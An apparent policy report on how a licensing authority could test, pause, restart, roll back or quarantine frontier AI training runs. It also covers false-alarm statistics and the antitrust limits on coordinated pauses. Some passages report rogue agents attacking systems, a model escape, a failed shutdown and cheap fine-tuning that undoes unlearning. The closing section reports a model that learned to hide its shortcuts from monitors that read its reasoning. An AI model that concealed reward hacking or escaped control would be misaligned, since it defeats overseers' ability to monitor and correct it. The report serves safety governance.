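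The size of the margin depends partly on how fully testing draws out a model's abilities. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave up to 12 models far larger token budgets than testers normally allow, along with repeated attempts. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On a test of real software engineering, nearly doubling an already large budget added only 0.3 points. All ten models tested on 71 hacking exercises were still improving noticeably at the limit of 50 million tokens, so even that budget did not reveal their full ability.

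McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, also found that newer models usually achieve more with a large budget. A test with a fixed budget can therefore understate each new generation's abilities by more than the last's. Larger budgets don't always help, though. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model often ran out of tokens on a hacking benchmark, yet a much bigger allowance barely improved its success rate. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR showing that, on some agent tasks, differences in elicitation changed results far more than differences between model versions. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

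A licence could require scores at several budgets. If scores have stopped rising as the budget grows, a small allowance for better elicitation may be enough. If they are still rising, the authority should assume that a determined attacker would get further. The scoring method should also suit the danger. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the model's submissions was right. That is reasonable for hacking, where an attacker can see which attempt worked, but it would overstate a model's ability to give medical advice, because a patient cannot tell which answer to trust.

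The rest of the margin has to cover improvement between tests. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reported that success rates on hacking exercises rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. That is roughly 5 points every ten days, though OpenAI was comparing successive models rather than checkpoints of one run. Checkpoints of the same model can also differ in capability. Anthropic gave the UK institute two checkpoints of Mythos Preview at different times, and only the later one completed both of the institute's simulated network attacks.

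In the invented run, the model's score rises from 45% on day 60 to 80% on day 100, or 0.875 points a day. Suppose that 80% is the dangerous level, that testing a checkpoint takes three days and that a retest takes two. A model that crosses the alarm level just after one checkpoint improves for almost ten days before the next and for five more during the test and retest, gaining about 13 points in total. If better elicitation would add another 12, the alarm level should be 80 − 13 − 12, or 55%.

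The model first exceeds 55% at the day-80 checkpoint, and the testers confirm the result on day 85. By then it would score 67% on the same test, or 79% with better elicitation, just short of the dangerous level. A threshold of 80% would not trigger action until the day-100 checkpoint, about two weeks after the model had become dangerous in the hands of users skilled at elicitation.

More frequent testing would shrink the margin. *Certified Safe* recommends that developers run cheap tests very often, moderately expensive ones often, and the full set at regular intervals. A daily cheap test that could trigger the full set early would cut the longest gap between tests from ten days to one. The alarm level could then rise to about 63%, so fewer harmless models would set off the alarm.

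### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose the developer tests each of ten checkpoints for three dangers, such as hacking, help with biological weapons and escape from human control. If each of the 30 tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, a harmless run has a 78.5% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of at least one false alarm, and harmless runs average 1.5 false alarms each. An authority that halted training at every alarm would therefore halt most harmless runs.

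The authority could instead require a second, independent test to confirm the first. The chance that a safe model fails both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, and the chance of a confirmed false alarm somewhere in the run falls to about 7%. However, this requirement would also miss more dangerous models. If each test catches a dangerous model 90% of the time, both catch it only 81% of the time.

The risk of missing a capability may be smaller than it looks, because the developer will test the model again in ten days. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing it at two successive checkpoints is 0.19 × 0.19, or under 4%. But if testers miss a capability because their elicitation is poor, they will probably keep missing it.

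In drug trials, statisticians correct for repeated looks at the data by fixing the chance of a false alarm for the whole trial and dividing it among the looks. The Pocock method uses the same threshold at every look, unlike the O'Brien–Fleming rule described earlier. With five looks, that threshold is about 2.4 standard errors, compared with the usual 2.0 for a single look. A later method, alpha spending, lets the board add or move looks as long as the total chance of a false alarm stays within the permitted 5%.

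The simplest correction for 30 AI tests would divide 5% by 30 and allow each test a false-alarm rate of 0.17%. This is too strict because, if scores follow a bell curve, a test that caught 90% of dangerous models at the 5% rate would catch only about half at 0.17%. Confirming a failed result works better because it gathers new evidence instead of applying a stricter threshold to the same evidence.

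A clinical trial accumulates data on an unchanging drug, so its early results are the least certain. Each training checkpoint is a somewhat different model and can have a full set of tests, so early results need not be less certain than later ones. An authority therefore has little reason to copy the very strict early thresholds of the O'Brien–Fleming method. It could allow a larger share of its total false-alarm probability at the checkpoints where the developer's forecast approaches the alarm level.

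All these figures change if the tests tend to err together. Berriche and colleagues found that a single underlying dimension explained 95% of the variation in scores across 23 tasks and ten models. This suggests that the 23 scores provide far less evidence than 23 independent tests would, though it doesn't show whether false alarms coincide. If the three tests at each checkpoint always erred together, the run would in effect have ten tests, and the chance of a false alarm would fall to the 40% calculated earlier.

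A retest is much less useful, however, if its errors are correlated with those of the first test. If each test has a false-alarm rate p and the correlation is r, the chance that both give a false alarm is p² + rp(1 − p). With p at 5% and r at 0.5, that is 2.6%, about ten times the 0.25% for independent tests. After one false alarm, the retest would give another more than half the time.

| What it takes to halt training | Chance of at least one mistaken halt in a harmless run | Chance of catching a dangerous model at one checkpoint |
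|---|---|---|
| Any one alarm | 78.5% | 90% |
| One alarm at a much stricter threshold | 5% | About 50% |
| An alarm and an independent retest | 7% | 81% |
| An alarm and a retest with correlation of 0.5 | 55% | 85.5% |

A good retest shares as little as possible with the first test. It needs new tasks, a different grader and preferably different people, because running the same questions again would mostly reproduce any errors in the first test.

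### A graded response

An authority could respond to an unconfirmed alarm by requiring immediate containment and a short retest, and to a confirmed alarm by ordering a full pause. Containment means that the company cuts the model's access to outside networks, stops staff from using it for other work and restricts copying of the checkpoint. Training could continue during the retest if the safety margin was built to cover those days, as in the example above, but not if the model would be using tools that might let it escape.

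A harmless run has an average of 1.5 false alarms, and a two-week pause for each would cost about $101 million in idle chips. Under the graded rule, the two-day retests would cost $14.4 million even if the chips stood idle during each one. Confirmed false alarms would add $5 million on average, as long as the retests were independent. Because a first alarm costs so little, the authority can set the alarm level low.

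Under this scheme, a departure from the forecast should lead to extra tests. A score above the alarm level, or a finding that experts cannot rule a danger out, should lead to containment and a retest. A breach should lead to immediate containment and then an investigation of the cause, because a retest cannot undo a breach. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alarms already works much like this.

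Some retests will take weeks. OpenAI took 25 days to get from "cannot rule out" to a firm finding about Astra. In the invented run, the same delay would last from day 60 to day 85, and the model would be far more capable by then. The licence therefore needs a deadline, after which an unresolved result counts as confirmed. Otherwise a company could keep training for as long as its tests stayed inconclusive.

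### Who runs the retest

The developer can start a retest fastest because it has the model, the machines and staff who know how to elicit the model's best performance, but it also has millions of dollars at stake in the result. Painter wanted much more outside review even of ordinary evaluations, because companies can publish detailed results without anyone checking whether the tests are good proxies for the danger. An outside evaluator should therefore choose and grade the retest, while the developer's engineers help with elicitation. The UK institute's work on Mythos Preview shows that a company can give outsiders access to a model before general release.

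Outside testers should normally work on the developer's isolated machines, because sending them the weights creates another copy that could be stolen. When OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra, it also promised to give outside testers recommended security controls for riskier evaluations. The escape at Meta began with a contractor's mistake, which is a good reason to make such controls compulsory.

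The evaluator should fix the tasks, the token budget and the pass mark before the retest starts, and every result should count. If a company could run three retests and rely on the most favourable one, a dangerous model that each test misses 10% of the time would have a 27% chance of getting through.

### When the results conflict

A clear retest only partly offsets an earlier alarm. Suppose experience suggests a 10% chance that a model at this stage is dangerous. With the error rates used above, one alarm raises that chance to 67%, and a clear retest lowers it to 17%, still above the original 10%. A second alarm would have raised it to 97%. Early in a run, when the starting chance might be only 1%, an alarm followed by a clear retest leaves it at about 2%, so the authority can relax sooner.

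The strength of the evidence also depends on the kind of test. If a model has broken into a hardened system it had never seen before, a later failure does not show that it lacks the ability. A high score on multiple-choice questions is much weaker evidence of ability, because the answers may have leaked into the training data.

The developer should have to explain conflicting results, because it has the logs and training data and can find out what happened. It could show that the first test contained leaked answers or that the grader had accepted a fake success. If it can't explain the conflict, containment should continue while an outside evaluator runs a third test designed to resolve it. The authority should need a confirmed result, a breach or a missed deadline to halt training altogether. If the developer is at fault for a delay in resolving the conflict, the authority should count the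 remaining doubt against it. If the authority's evaluator is late, containment should continue, but the lateness alone should not stop training.

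## The pause order: what stops, for how long, and how work resumes

When a confirmed test result, a breach or a missed deadline halts a training run, the company still has a working model. A pause order therefore has to cover both the run and what the company may do with that model.

### What the order covers

An order that stopped only training would leave most of the immediate danger in place. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested at the time, so a ban on training would not have stopped them. Better tools and larger token budgets can also make a saved checkpoint more useful to an attacker without further training. If staff kept using the model to write code, it would still have access to the company's systems.

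*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) lists four things a developer should pause after a failed evaluation: developing the model and similar ones, releasing them, giving customers access to similar models already on sale, and publishing related research. An order issued partway through a training run needs more detail about work inside the company.

| Activity | Danger if it continues | What the order could require |
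|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining | The model's general ability keeps rising | Save a checkpoint and stop |
| RL | The model gets better at the tasks it is rewarded for, and acts while it learns | Stop at once |
| Tool use | The model can reach other systems | Allow only approved tests on isolated machines |
| Internal use | Staff give the model access to code, data and passwords | Stop, except for people investigating the failure |
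| Generating training data for other models | Another model can learn the dangerous skill from the output | Stop, and list the data already produced |
| Sibling runs | A model trained in a similar way may have the same ability | Test within days, and stop any that fail |
| Fine-tuned copies | They keep most of the original's abilities and may lack its safeguards | Treat them like the original |

Training data written by the paused model is easy to overlook. Developers often train one model on another's output, such as worked solutions to programming problems. If the paused model had written thousands of accounts of successful break-ins, a smaller model trained on them could learn part of the skill without anyone copying the weights.

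Sibling runs are the hardest item to define. Alaga and Schuett suggest comparing architecture, size, training data and computation, but don't specify how similar is too similar. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies not yet at the frontier, would extend a halt to models of comparable or greater capability. Capability is a more relevant criterion, but nobody knows a sibling's capability until someone tests it. Ancestry is quicker to establish, because the company's records show which runs started from the same checkpoint or used the same RL tasks. The authority could list siblings by ancestry on the first day, then add or remove models based on tests.

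Two items on Alaga and Schuett's list need more caution. The authority should normally test a similar model that is already on sale before restricting it, because customers may depend on it. A ban on publishing research would face a much stronger free-speech objection in the United States than an order about chips.

### Work that continues

A pause order that stopped all work on the model would be very hard to lift. Alaga and Schuett want a developer to do four things during a pause: contain the model, find out why it failed, make it safer and put controls around it. Engineers can contain the model while it is switched off, but they have to run it to investigate the failure and train it to change its behaviour.

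Even a retest may involve training. In its template, METR expects testers to try fine-tuning the model for harmful tasks, as someone who stole the weights might. This gives a better measure of the danger, but it also produces copies more dangerous than the original, so the pause order has to cover them too.

The order should exempt monitoring, security repairs and approved safety tests. Security staff should never have to wait for permission to close a network route or change a password. Safety training needs tighter limits, because some of it also makes a model more capable. Alaga and Schuett give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training. They suggest restricting the data and computation for such work and setting a maximum acceptable gain in capability.

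In the invented run, the authority could let the company use 1,000 of its 100,000 chips for safety work. Over two weeks, those chips would do as much computation as all 100,000 do in about three and a half hours. But a little well-chosen fine-tuning can change a model a good deal, so the company would have to repeat the failed test afterwards.

The order could list the permitted jobs so that the company can't define safety work too broadly. The company could add a job by describing it to the authority a day ahead, and the authority could object. OpenAI similarly cleared its paused workloads one at a time, though it made those decisions itself.

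### Who can stop a run, and for how long

A short stop costs little. If the company saves a checkpoint every hour, stopping without warning discards at most an hour's computation, worth $200,000. The licence can therefore let the company's safety staff, an inspector on site or the authority's duty officer each stop a run on their own authority, without senior approval. If such an order lasted 72 hours, a mistaken one would cost up to $14.4 million in idle chips. After 72 hours, a senior official would have to confirm the order in writing or let the run continue.

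The deadlines in existing rules and proposals are too long for a training run. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last 45 days. In the invented run, that would idle $216 million of chip time, more than the $192 million needed to finish training. METR's template instead requires a company to halt frontier development if it can't confirm, within four weeks of starting a full capability evaluation, that its security matches the model's capabilities. If the company started the evaluation on day 60, it could keep training until day 88.

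A more suitable timetable might be:

- A confirmed order lasts 14 days, including the first 72 hours.
- The authority can renew it for another 14 days, but only after making a new finding that the danger remains.
- After receiving a restart case, the authority has two days to identify anything missing and seven days from receiving a complete case to decide.

The two-day limit stops officials from delaying the decision by repeatedly asking for more documents. The pause has an expiry date because officials have a reason to leave it in place, since they are more likely to be blamed for a disaster they allowed than for a useful model they delayed. The pause on gain-of-function research had no expiry date and lasted three years.

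A pause order can lapse before the authority's decision on restarting is due. If the company submits a complete restart case on the tenth day of the order, the authority's answer is due on the seventeenth day, but the order lapses after the fourteenth unless it is renewed. The licence could extend the order automatically, but only until the answer is due. If the authority missed that deadline, the case would go to a more senior official, who would have perhaps two days to decide.

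If that official also failed to act, the order would lapse for the training run, but the ban on outside network access and the limits on copying the model would remain until somebody made a decision. Under a clinical hold, by contrast, a drug trial stays stopped until the regulator answers. Letting the pause lapse puts more pressure on the authority to decide, but also creates some risk that a dangerous run restarts because officials were slow.

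### The restart case

The company should have to show that training can safely continue, because it has the model, the logs and the people who understand them. Its restart case needs four parts:

- A new measurement of the capability that caused the pause. If the company argues that the model lacks the dangerous ability, METR's template would have it show that the model fails tasks the ability depends on, even after a serious attempt to make it succeed.
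- Tests of the safeguards under attack, including a live test of the emergency shutdown, which failed at OpenAI in September.
- Evidence that security has improved enough for the model the company expects to have at the next checkpoint. In August, OpenAI described a standard that an outside team could test: breaking into one workload should not, by itself, give access to the internet or to other internal networks.
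- A revised forecast for the rest of the run. It should account for any improvements in training methods made during the pause. Alaga and Schuett warn that such improvements could accumulate and cause a sudden jump in capability when large-scale training resumes.

The company should also explain why the model failed. AI developers can test an explanation on earlier versions of the model, a check that Juno didn't have after the deaths in its leukaemia trial. For example, if the company blames a batch of RL tasks introduced on day 52, but the day-50 checkpoint already has the ability, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

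Alaga and Schuett suggest it may make sense to set a higher standard for resuming than for pausing, with harder and more varied tests. The error rates used earlier support this. If a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before testing, two independent alarms raise the chance to 97%. One passing result then lowers it only to 79%, and two lower it to 28%. It takes three to bring it below the original 10%, and all three must be independent of one another and of the tests that raised the alarm. A company that can't produce that much evidence would have to accept that the model may be dangerous and rely on its safeguards and security.

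After reviewing the case, the authority can let the run resume with or without limits, keep it paused, or end it. It should quickly let the run resume without limits if the failure was a false alarm, for instance because the test answers had leaked into the training data.

Limits will often be the best choice when the danger is real but manageable. In the invented run, the model completes 45% of the hacking tasks on day 60, and the company expects 62.5% on day 80 and 80% on day 100. If the authority judges the improved security good enough for a model that completes up to 65%, it could allow 20 more days of training, then require a test and a new safety case for the rest. METR's template similarly lets the company scale up a model only as far as a safety case approved by a third party allows. The authority could also permit pretraining but not RL, or RL without any tools that reach a network.

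The run should stay paused if the case is incomplete or a safeguard fails its test. Ending the run permanently is a much graver step, suited to a model that nobody knows how to make safe. The authority should first have to find that no limited restart would work. The $288 million already spent should not affect the decision, since the company can't recover it either way. If the run ends, the company loses the value of the finished model, less the $192 million it would have cost to complete. The day-60 weights would still exist, and the authority would have to decide separately what happens to them.

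### What a pause costs

In the hypothetical training run, leaving the chips idle for 14 days costs $67.2 million. Suppose the danger is an attack that would do $1 billion of damage. The pause breaks even if it cuts the probability of that attack by 67.2 ÷ 1,000, or about 6.7 percentage points, for example from 10% to 3.3%.

This simple calculation omits several things. The company could use the chips for other work, which would lower the cost of a pause. Alaga and Schuett pass on advice that developers should plan in advance which projects would use the idle chips, and avoid promising release dates. A late model may also lose customers, which would raise the cost. The harm could also be much larger. METR's template mentions one definition of catastrophic risk as thousands of deaths or the equivalent of billions of dollars in damage. If officials value each life at $10 million, a thousand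 deaths count as $10 billion.

| Cost of the 14-day pause | Cut in probability needed for a $1 billion harm | For $10 billion | For $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million (other work recovers 70% of the chips' cost) | 2.0 points | 0.2 points | 0.02 points |
| $67 million (chips idle) | 6.7 points | 0.67 points | 0.07 points |
| $167 million (chips idle, plus $100 million in lost business) | 16.7 points | 1.7 points | 0.17 points |

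For the largest harms, the required reduction is too small for any test to measure. The decision then depends on how seriously officials take the possibility of such a harm, and a determined official could justify almost any pause by imagining a large enough harm. This is another reason for the authority to set its thresholds before the training run.

The table overstates the cost to society in one respect, because some of the lost business goes to competitors, whose gain offsets part of the company's loss. It may also overstate the benefit, because the pause could increase the danger elsewhere if a more careless competitor takes the lead.

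A pause also does no good if the model is harmless. After one alarm, the model in the earlier example has a 67% chance of being dangerous. To break even against a $1 billion harm, a pause would have to cut the probability that a dangerous model causes that harm by 10 percentage points. Early in a run, when the chance of danger after one alarm is only about 15%, the required cut is 44 points. On these figures, cheap containment is the better choice until a retest confirms the alarm.

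The benefit also depends on what people do during the pause. If the company restarts with the same model and safeguards, the pause has only postponed the harm. Each idle day costs $4.8 million, so to be worthwhile it has to cut the probability of a $1 billion harm by about half a percentage point. The first few days could easily do that if engineers used them to find and close an open route to the internet, but a day spent waiting for an official to read a file probably wouldn't.

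### The fear of falling behind

The usual objection to a pause is that competitors keep going. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that no single company could risk slowing down alone, even as more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international framework to control the pace. Anthropic's policy change in February reflected the same fear. According to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026), the company stopped promising to delay dangerous work on its own when it lacked a significant lead.

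A licence binds every domestic company, but when one company's model fails a test, only that company has to stop, and its rivals gain two weeks on it. Over several years this may be fair, since any company could be the next to fail. This arrangement also rewards companies that invest in safety and avoid failures. But it gives companies a strong reason to make their tests easier, so outside evaluators need to control the retests.

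Foreign competitors are a harder problem. On 12 September, the leaders of four American AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, promoted the counterargument that slowing down lets adversaries catch up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose essay had prompted the endorsements, accepted a version of this argument. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, above all China, because beyond that Chinese projects would pull ahead.

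By that standard, a two-week pause is usually acceptable. If American companies were six months ahead and their rivals kept working at the same pace, one pause would cut the lead by about 8% and three would cut it by 23%. A six-month pause would eliminate it. These figures assume that the paused company is the national leader and that no other American company is close behind. If one is, the country would lose less of its lead.

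Alaga and Schuett also thought the concern about China was overblown. They expected pauses to be short, American export controls to limit China's supply of advanced chips, and Chinese companies to have less incentive to build frontier models because they feared their government's reaction. The last reason is less convincing now. Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that by September 2026 people were comparing the competition between American and Chinese AI companies to an arms race. The first reason still holds, but only if the authority keeps its pauses short.

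### Pausing together

Competitors can't overtake a paused company if they pause too. Alaga and Schuett propose that when one developer's model fails an evaluation, other developers learn of it and also stop work on similar models. They all resume work once they meet certain safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to arrange this.

Under voluntary pausing, companies publish their test results, and public pressure pushes them to stop training. This version is the easiest to start but the weakest, because nobody can enforce it. Something close to it happened in the summer of 2026. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two leading AI companies, first OpenAI and then Anthropic, disclosed temporary pauses in some advanced training.

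Under a pausing agreement, companies sign a contract to have a third party test their models, to tell one another about failures and to pause together. A company that breaks the contract pays a penalty, but it could still decide that continuing was worth the penalty. An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum could instead make pausing a condition of membership.

With a mutual auditor, each company signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor. The auditor runs the tests, tells all the companies when to stop and decides when they may resume. Alaga and Schuett considered this the best balance between usefulness and what companies might accept, though they doubted that companies would readily give one auditor so much power.

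Under required pausing, the law makes companies run the tests and stop if a model fails. A regulator notifies the other developers, supervises the investigation and decides when work resumes. Alaga and Schuett wanted governments to adopt this version eventually, but expected it to take time.

In the United States, agreements between AI companies to pause may be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons for them. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause as a limit on output, because rivals would be agreeing to hold back new models. A company that lost such a case could have to pay three times the damages.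 The European Union has a similar ban on agreements that restrict competition.

Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe, but doubts that company lawyers would want to test this in court.

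The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Felstead sees little risk in voluntary pausing, because a company that decides for itself has not agreed to anything. A pausing agreement carries the most risk. A mutual auditor is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products. The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties, are also evidence of an illegal agreement.

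This problem reached a court in September 2026. Amodei's essay had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, and Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that they didn't need to wait for one. Six days after the essay appeared, subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the four had illegally agreed to slow down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely largely on the essay and the other leaders' public replies. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking for regulation.

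An exemption looks unlikely. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety rules and permission to agree on limits. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors. Huamani and Chan reported a similar objection from Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, that a few powerful companies in one country would be writing the rules for everyone.

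Official guidance on antitrust law has more support than an exemption from it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes Anthropic asking regulators to clarify which kinds of safety cooperation are legal. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. One preferred regulation of AI to any special treatment under antitrust law. Guidance could reduce the legal risk to companies of sharing test methods, for instance, but private plaintiffs could still sue over a pause.

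A legal duty to pause largely removes the antitrust problem, as Felstead argues, because a company that obeys a binding law is not conspiring with its competitors. In Alaga and Schuett's fourth version, the regulator asks other developers to suspend similar work, but a binding order would protect them better than a request. The authority should also pass on the warning, so that rivals don't need to discuss their plans with one another.

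Even with that power, the authority should be reluctant to pause every company's training. If four companies each had a run like the hypothetical one, pausing them all for two weeks would idle $269 million of chips. A company that had fallen behind might welcome a failed test, because an industry-wide pause would give it time to catch up. The authority could instead order the other three to test for the same ability within a few days, and pause only the runs that fail or that their developers cannot test in time.

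## Rollback, quarantine and deletion of the weights

After a pause order stops the hypothetical run on day 60, the authority must decide what happens to the failed checkpoint, earlier checkpoints and any fine-tuned copies. It can order a rollback, which makes the company resume from an earlier checkpoint but may change nothing. It can order a quarantine, which locks the weights away, though they could still leak. It can also order the weights deleted, which is irreversible.

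### What a rollback restores

To resume from day 50, engineers restore that day's weights, running averages, settings and position in the data. The averages take up the most space. Adam, a widely used optimiser (the software that sets how far each weight moves), keeps two for every weight, one of recent gradients (the direction and size of the change computed from each batch of data) and one of their squares. For RL, engineers also need that day's versions of the tasks, graders and tools.

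A model with a trillion weights would take up about 2 terabytes in the form that people run. The optimizer's two running averages and a more precise copy of the weights would add about 12 more. Storing all ten of the run's tested checkpoints would take 140 terabytes and cost $2,800 a month, at $20 per terabyte. This is cheap enough that a licence can require the company to keep every tested checkpoint until the run ends, though each one gives a thief another target. Storing the averages separately would not stop a thief for long, because someone with enough chips could rebuild them by restarting training with very small adjustments to the weights.

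Going back to day 50 discards $48 million of computation, far more than the cost of storage, and delays the finished model by ten days. More frequent checkpoints can reduce the loss. If the company saved one every day, it could test all nine between day 50 and day 60 at the same time. If the ability first appeared on day 57, resuming from day 56 would discard only $19.2 million of computation.

### Why an unchanged rerun fails

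Rerunning the training never reproduces the weights exactly, because thousands of chips add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. The model's general abilities should still be much the same, since the same data, tasks and rewards produce them. Developers rely on this regularity when they forecast a model's average error.

In the invented run, the hacking score rises by 0.875 points a day after day 60. If it rose at the same rate before then, the day-50 checkpoint would score about 36%, and ten days of identical training would bring the score back to 45%. The company would have spent $48 million to get the same result as a ten-day pause, which would have left the chips free for other work.

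Habits that a model picks up in RL may depend more on chance, because training can only reward behaviour that the model happens to try. But training pressures also affect these habits, and Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal way to measure which pressures make a trait more common. A company with such measurements would know what to change before it reran any training.

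Before ordering a rollback, a licensing authority should find out which stage of training caused the failure, or it might discard the wrong one. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that most safety-relevant traits in its Gemini models came from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning contributed much less, so undoing it in a model like Gemini would leave most of those traits in place. The team warns that other families of models may differ.

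### Changing the data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can stay ignorant of a dangerous subject. The team removed text related to biological weapons from the training data, then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter dropped every document that contained two or more words from a list, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions without a list of answer choices, and their other abilities did not suffer.

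The filtered models also resisted relearning what they had missed for up to 10,000 training steps when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. By comparison, attackers can usually undo safeguards added after training within several hundred steps.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on data filtered to remove medical content, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. At the largest size, removing individual tokens produced a model only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents produced a model only as good as one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation. Both methods worked better on larger models.

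Fine-tuning can undo data filtering at low cost, so these results are weaker than they sound. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculated that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for an attacker who already had suitable text. They also trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on data without viral proteins. Filtering made the larger models clearly worse at predicting how mutations affect viruses, but fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance, at a cost of about $80 for the largest model.

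The cost of recovery rises with model size. In the protein models, it grew roughly 30- to 80-fold as the number of weights grew 20-fold. If that trend continued up to a trillion weights, recovery would cost between $40,000 and $400,000. This is a very long extrapolation, and it goes from proteins to language, but even the higher figure is less than a thousandth of the hypothetical run's budget. Filtering would hinder a careless or poor thief, but one able to steal a frontier model could probably afford to reverse the filtering.

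Filtering also has to be done early. If text about a dangerous subject is spread evenly through the data, the day-50 checkpoint has already been trained on five-sixths as much of it as the day-60 checkpoint. To remove that knowledge by filtering, the company would have to start again from day 0 and lose all $288 million spent so far. O'Brien and colleagues' more selective filter used about 0.8% of the computation needed for training, or $4 million in the invented run, so the authority should require filtering before training begins. Filtering will probably work better for some dangers than others. A model can do without facts about particular viruses, but skill at hacking overlaps heavily with skill at programming, which the company wants.

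Filtering fine-tuning data can fail even when the engineers know what they are looking for. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied traits of Gemini, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail people in a contrived test. Another model, the teacher, had written the example answers in the fine-tuning data. For some small sets of prompts, dropping the examples did not remove the trait, but having a different teacher answer the same prompts did. One hypothesis they consider is that a model can pass on traits through text unrelated to them. After a rollback, the company should therefore keep all of the failed model's output out of the new training data, including output that looks harmless.

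### Removing knowledge afterwards

Many companies would rather edit the day-60 model than roll it back. "Unlearning" methods try to remove knowledge from a finished model. O'Brien and colleagues tested one of the best, called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous text. One clear advantage over filtering was that the circuit-broken models mostly couldn't use a passage containing the answer when testers gave them one, while the filtered models could. But fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles with no dangerous content quickly undid circuit breaking. None of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a passage containing the answer.

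Unlearning may be good enough for a model that customers reach only through the company's own servers, where they can't alter the weights. But anyone who stole the weights could try to fine-tune the ability back. If a company relies on unlearning in its case for restarting training, the case should include a serious attempt to do the same, and the authority should keep the edited model under the same security as the original.

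Developers may eventually be able to confine a dangerous ability to a removable part of the model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a method that puts each sensitive subject in its own module during pretraining. With a module removed, the model performed about as well as one trained on filtered data. The method needed only one training run, while filtering took five times the computation because each combination of subjects required its own model. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies a similar idea to RL. It adds two small sets of weights to the model and prevents any attempt that a monitor flags as bad behaviour from changing the set that the developer will keep. The developer then discards the other set. If this worked at full scale, an authority could order the company to remove one component instead of carrying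 out a $48 million rollback, although bad behaviour that the monitor missed would still train the part that stays.

### A fault with a date

The case for rollback is strongest when a mistake entered the training run on a known day. Google disclosed such a mistake in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explained that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well as to its work, so the model could avoid the penalty by not mentioning its shortcuts.

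When a penalty depended on its reasoning, a model learned to take shortcuts without mentioning them, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). This was a small run that was not part of any production model. Mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

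A checkpoint from before such a mistake would lack most of the concealment, and monitors that read the model's reasoning would work better on it. Rolling back is also safer than trying to train the later model to be open, which might teach it to hide more skilfully. But a rollback would not stop the model from taking shortcuts, because it was already taking some silently at the start and some tasks would still reward them.

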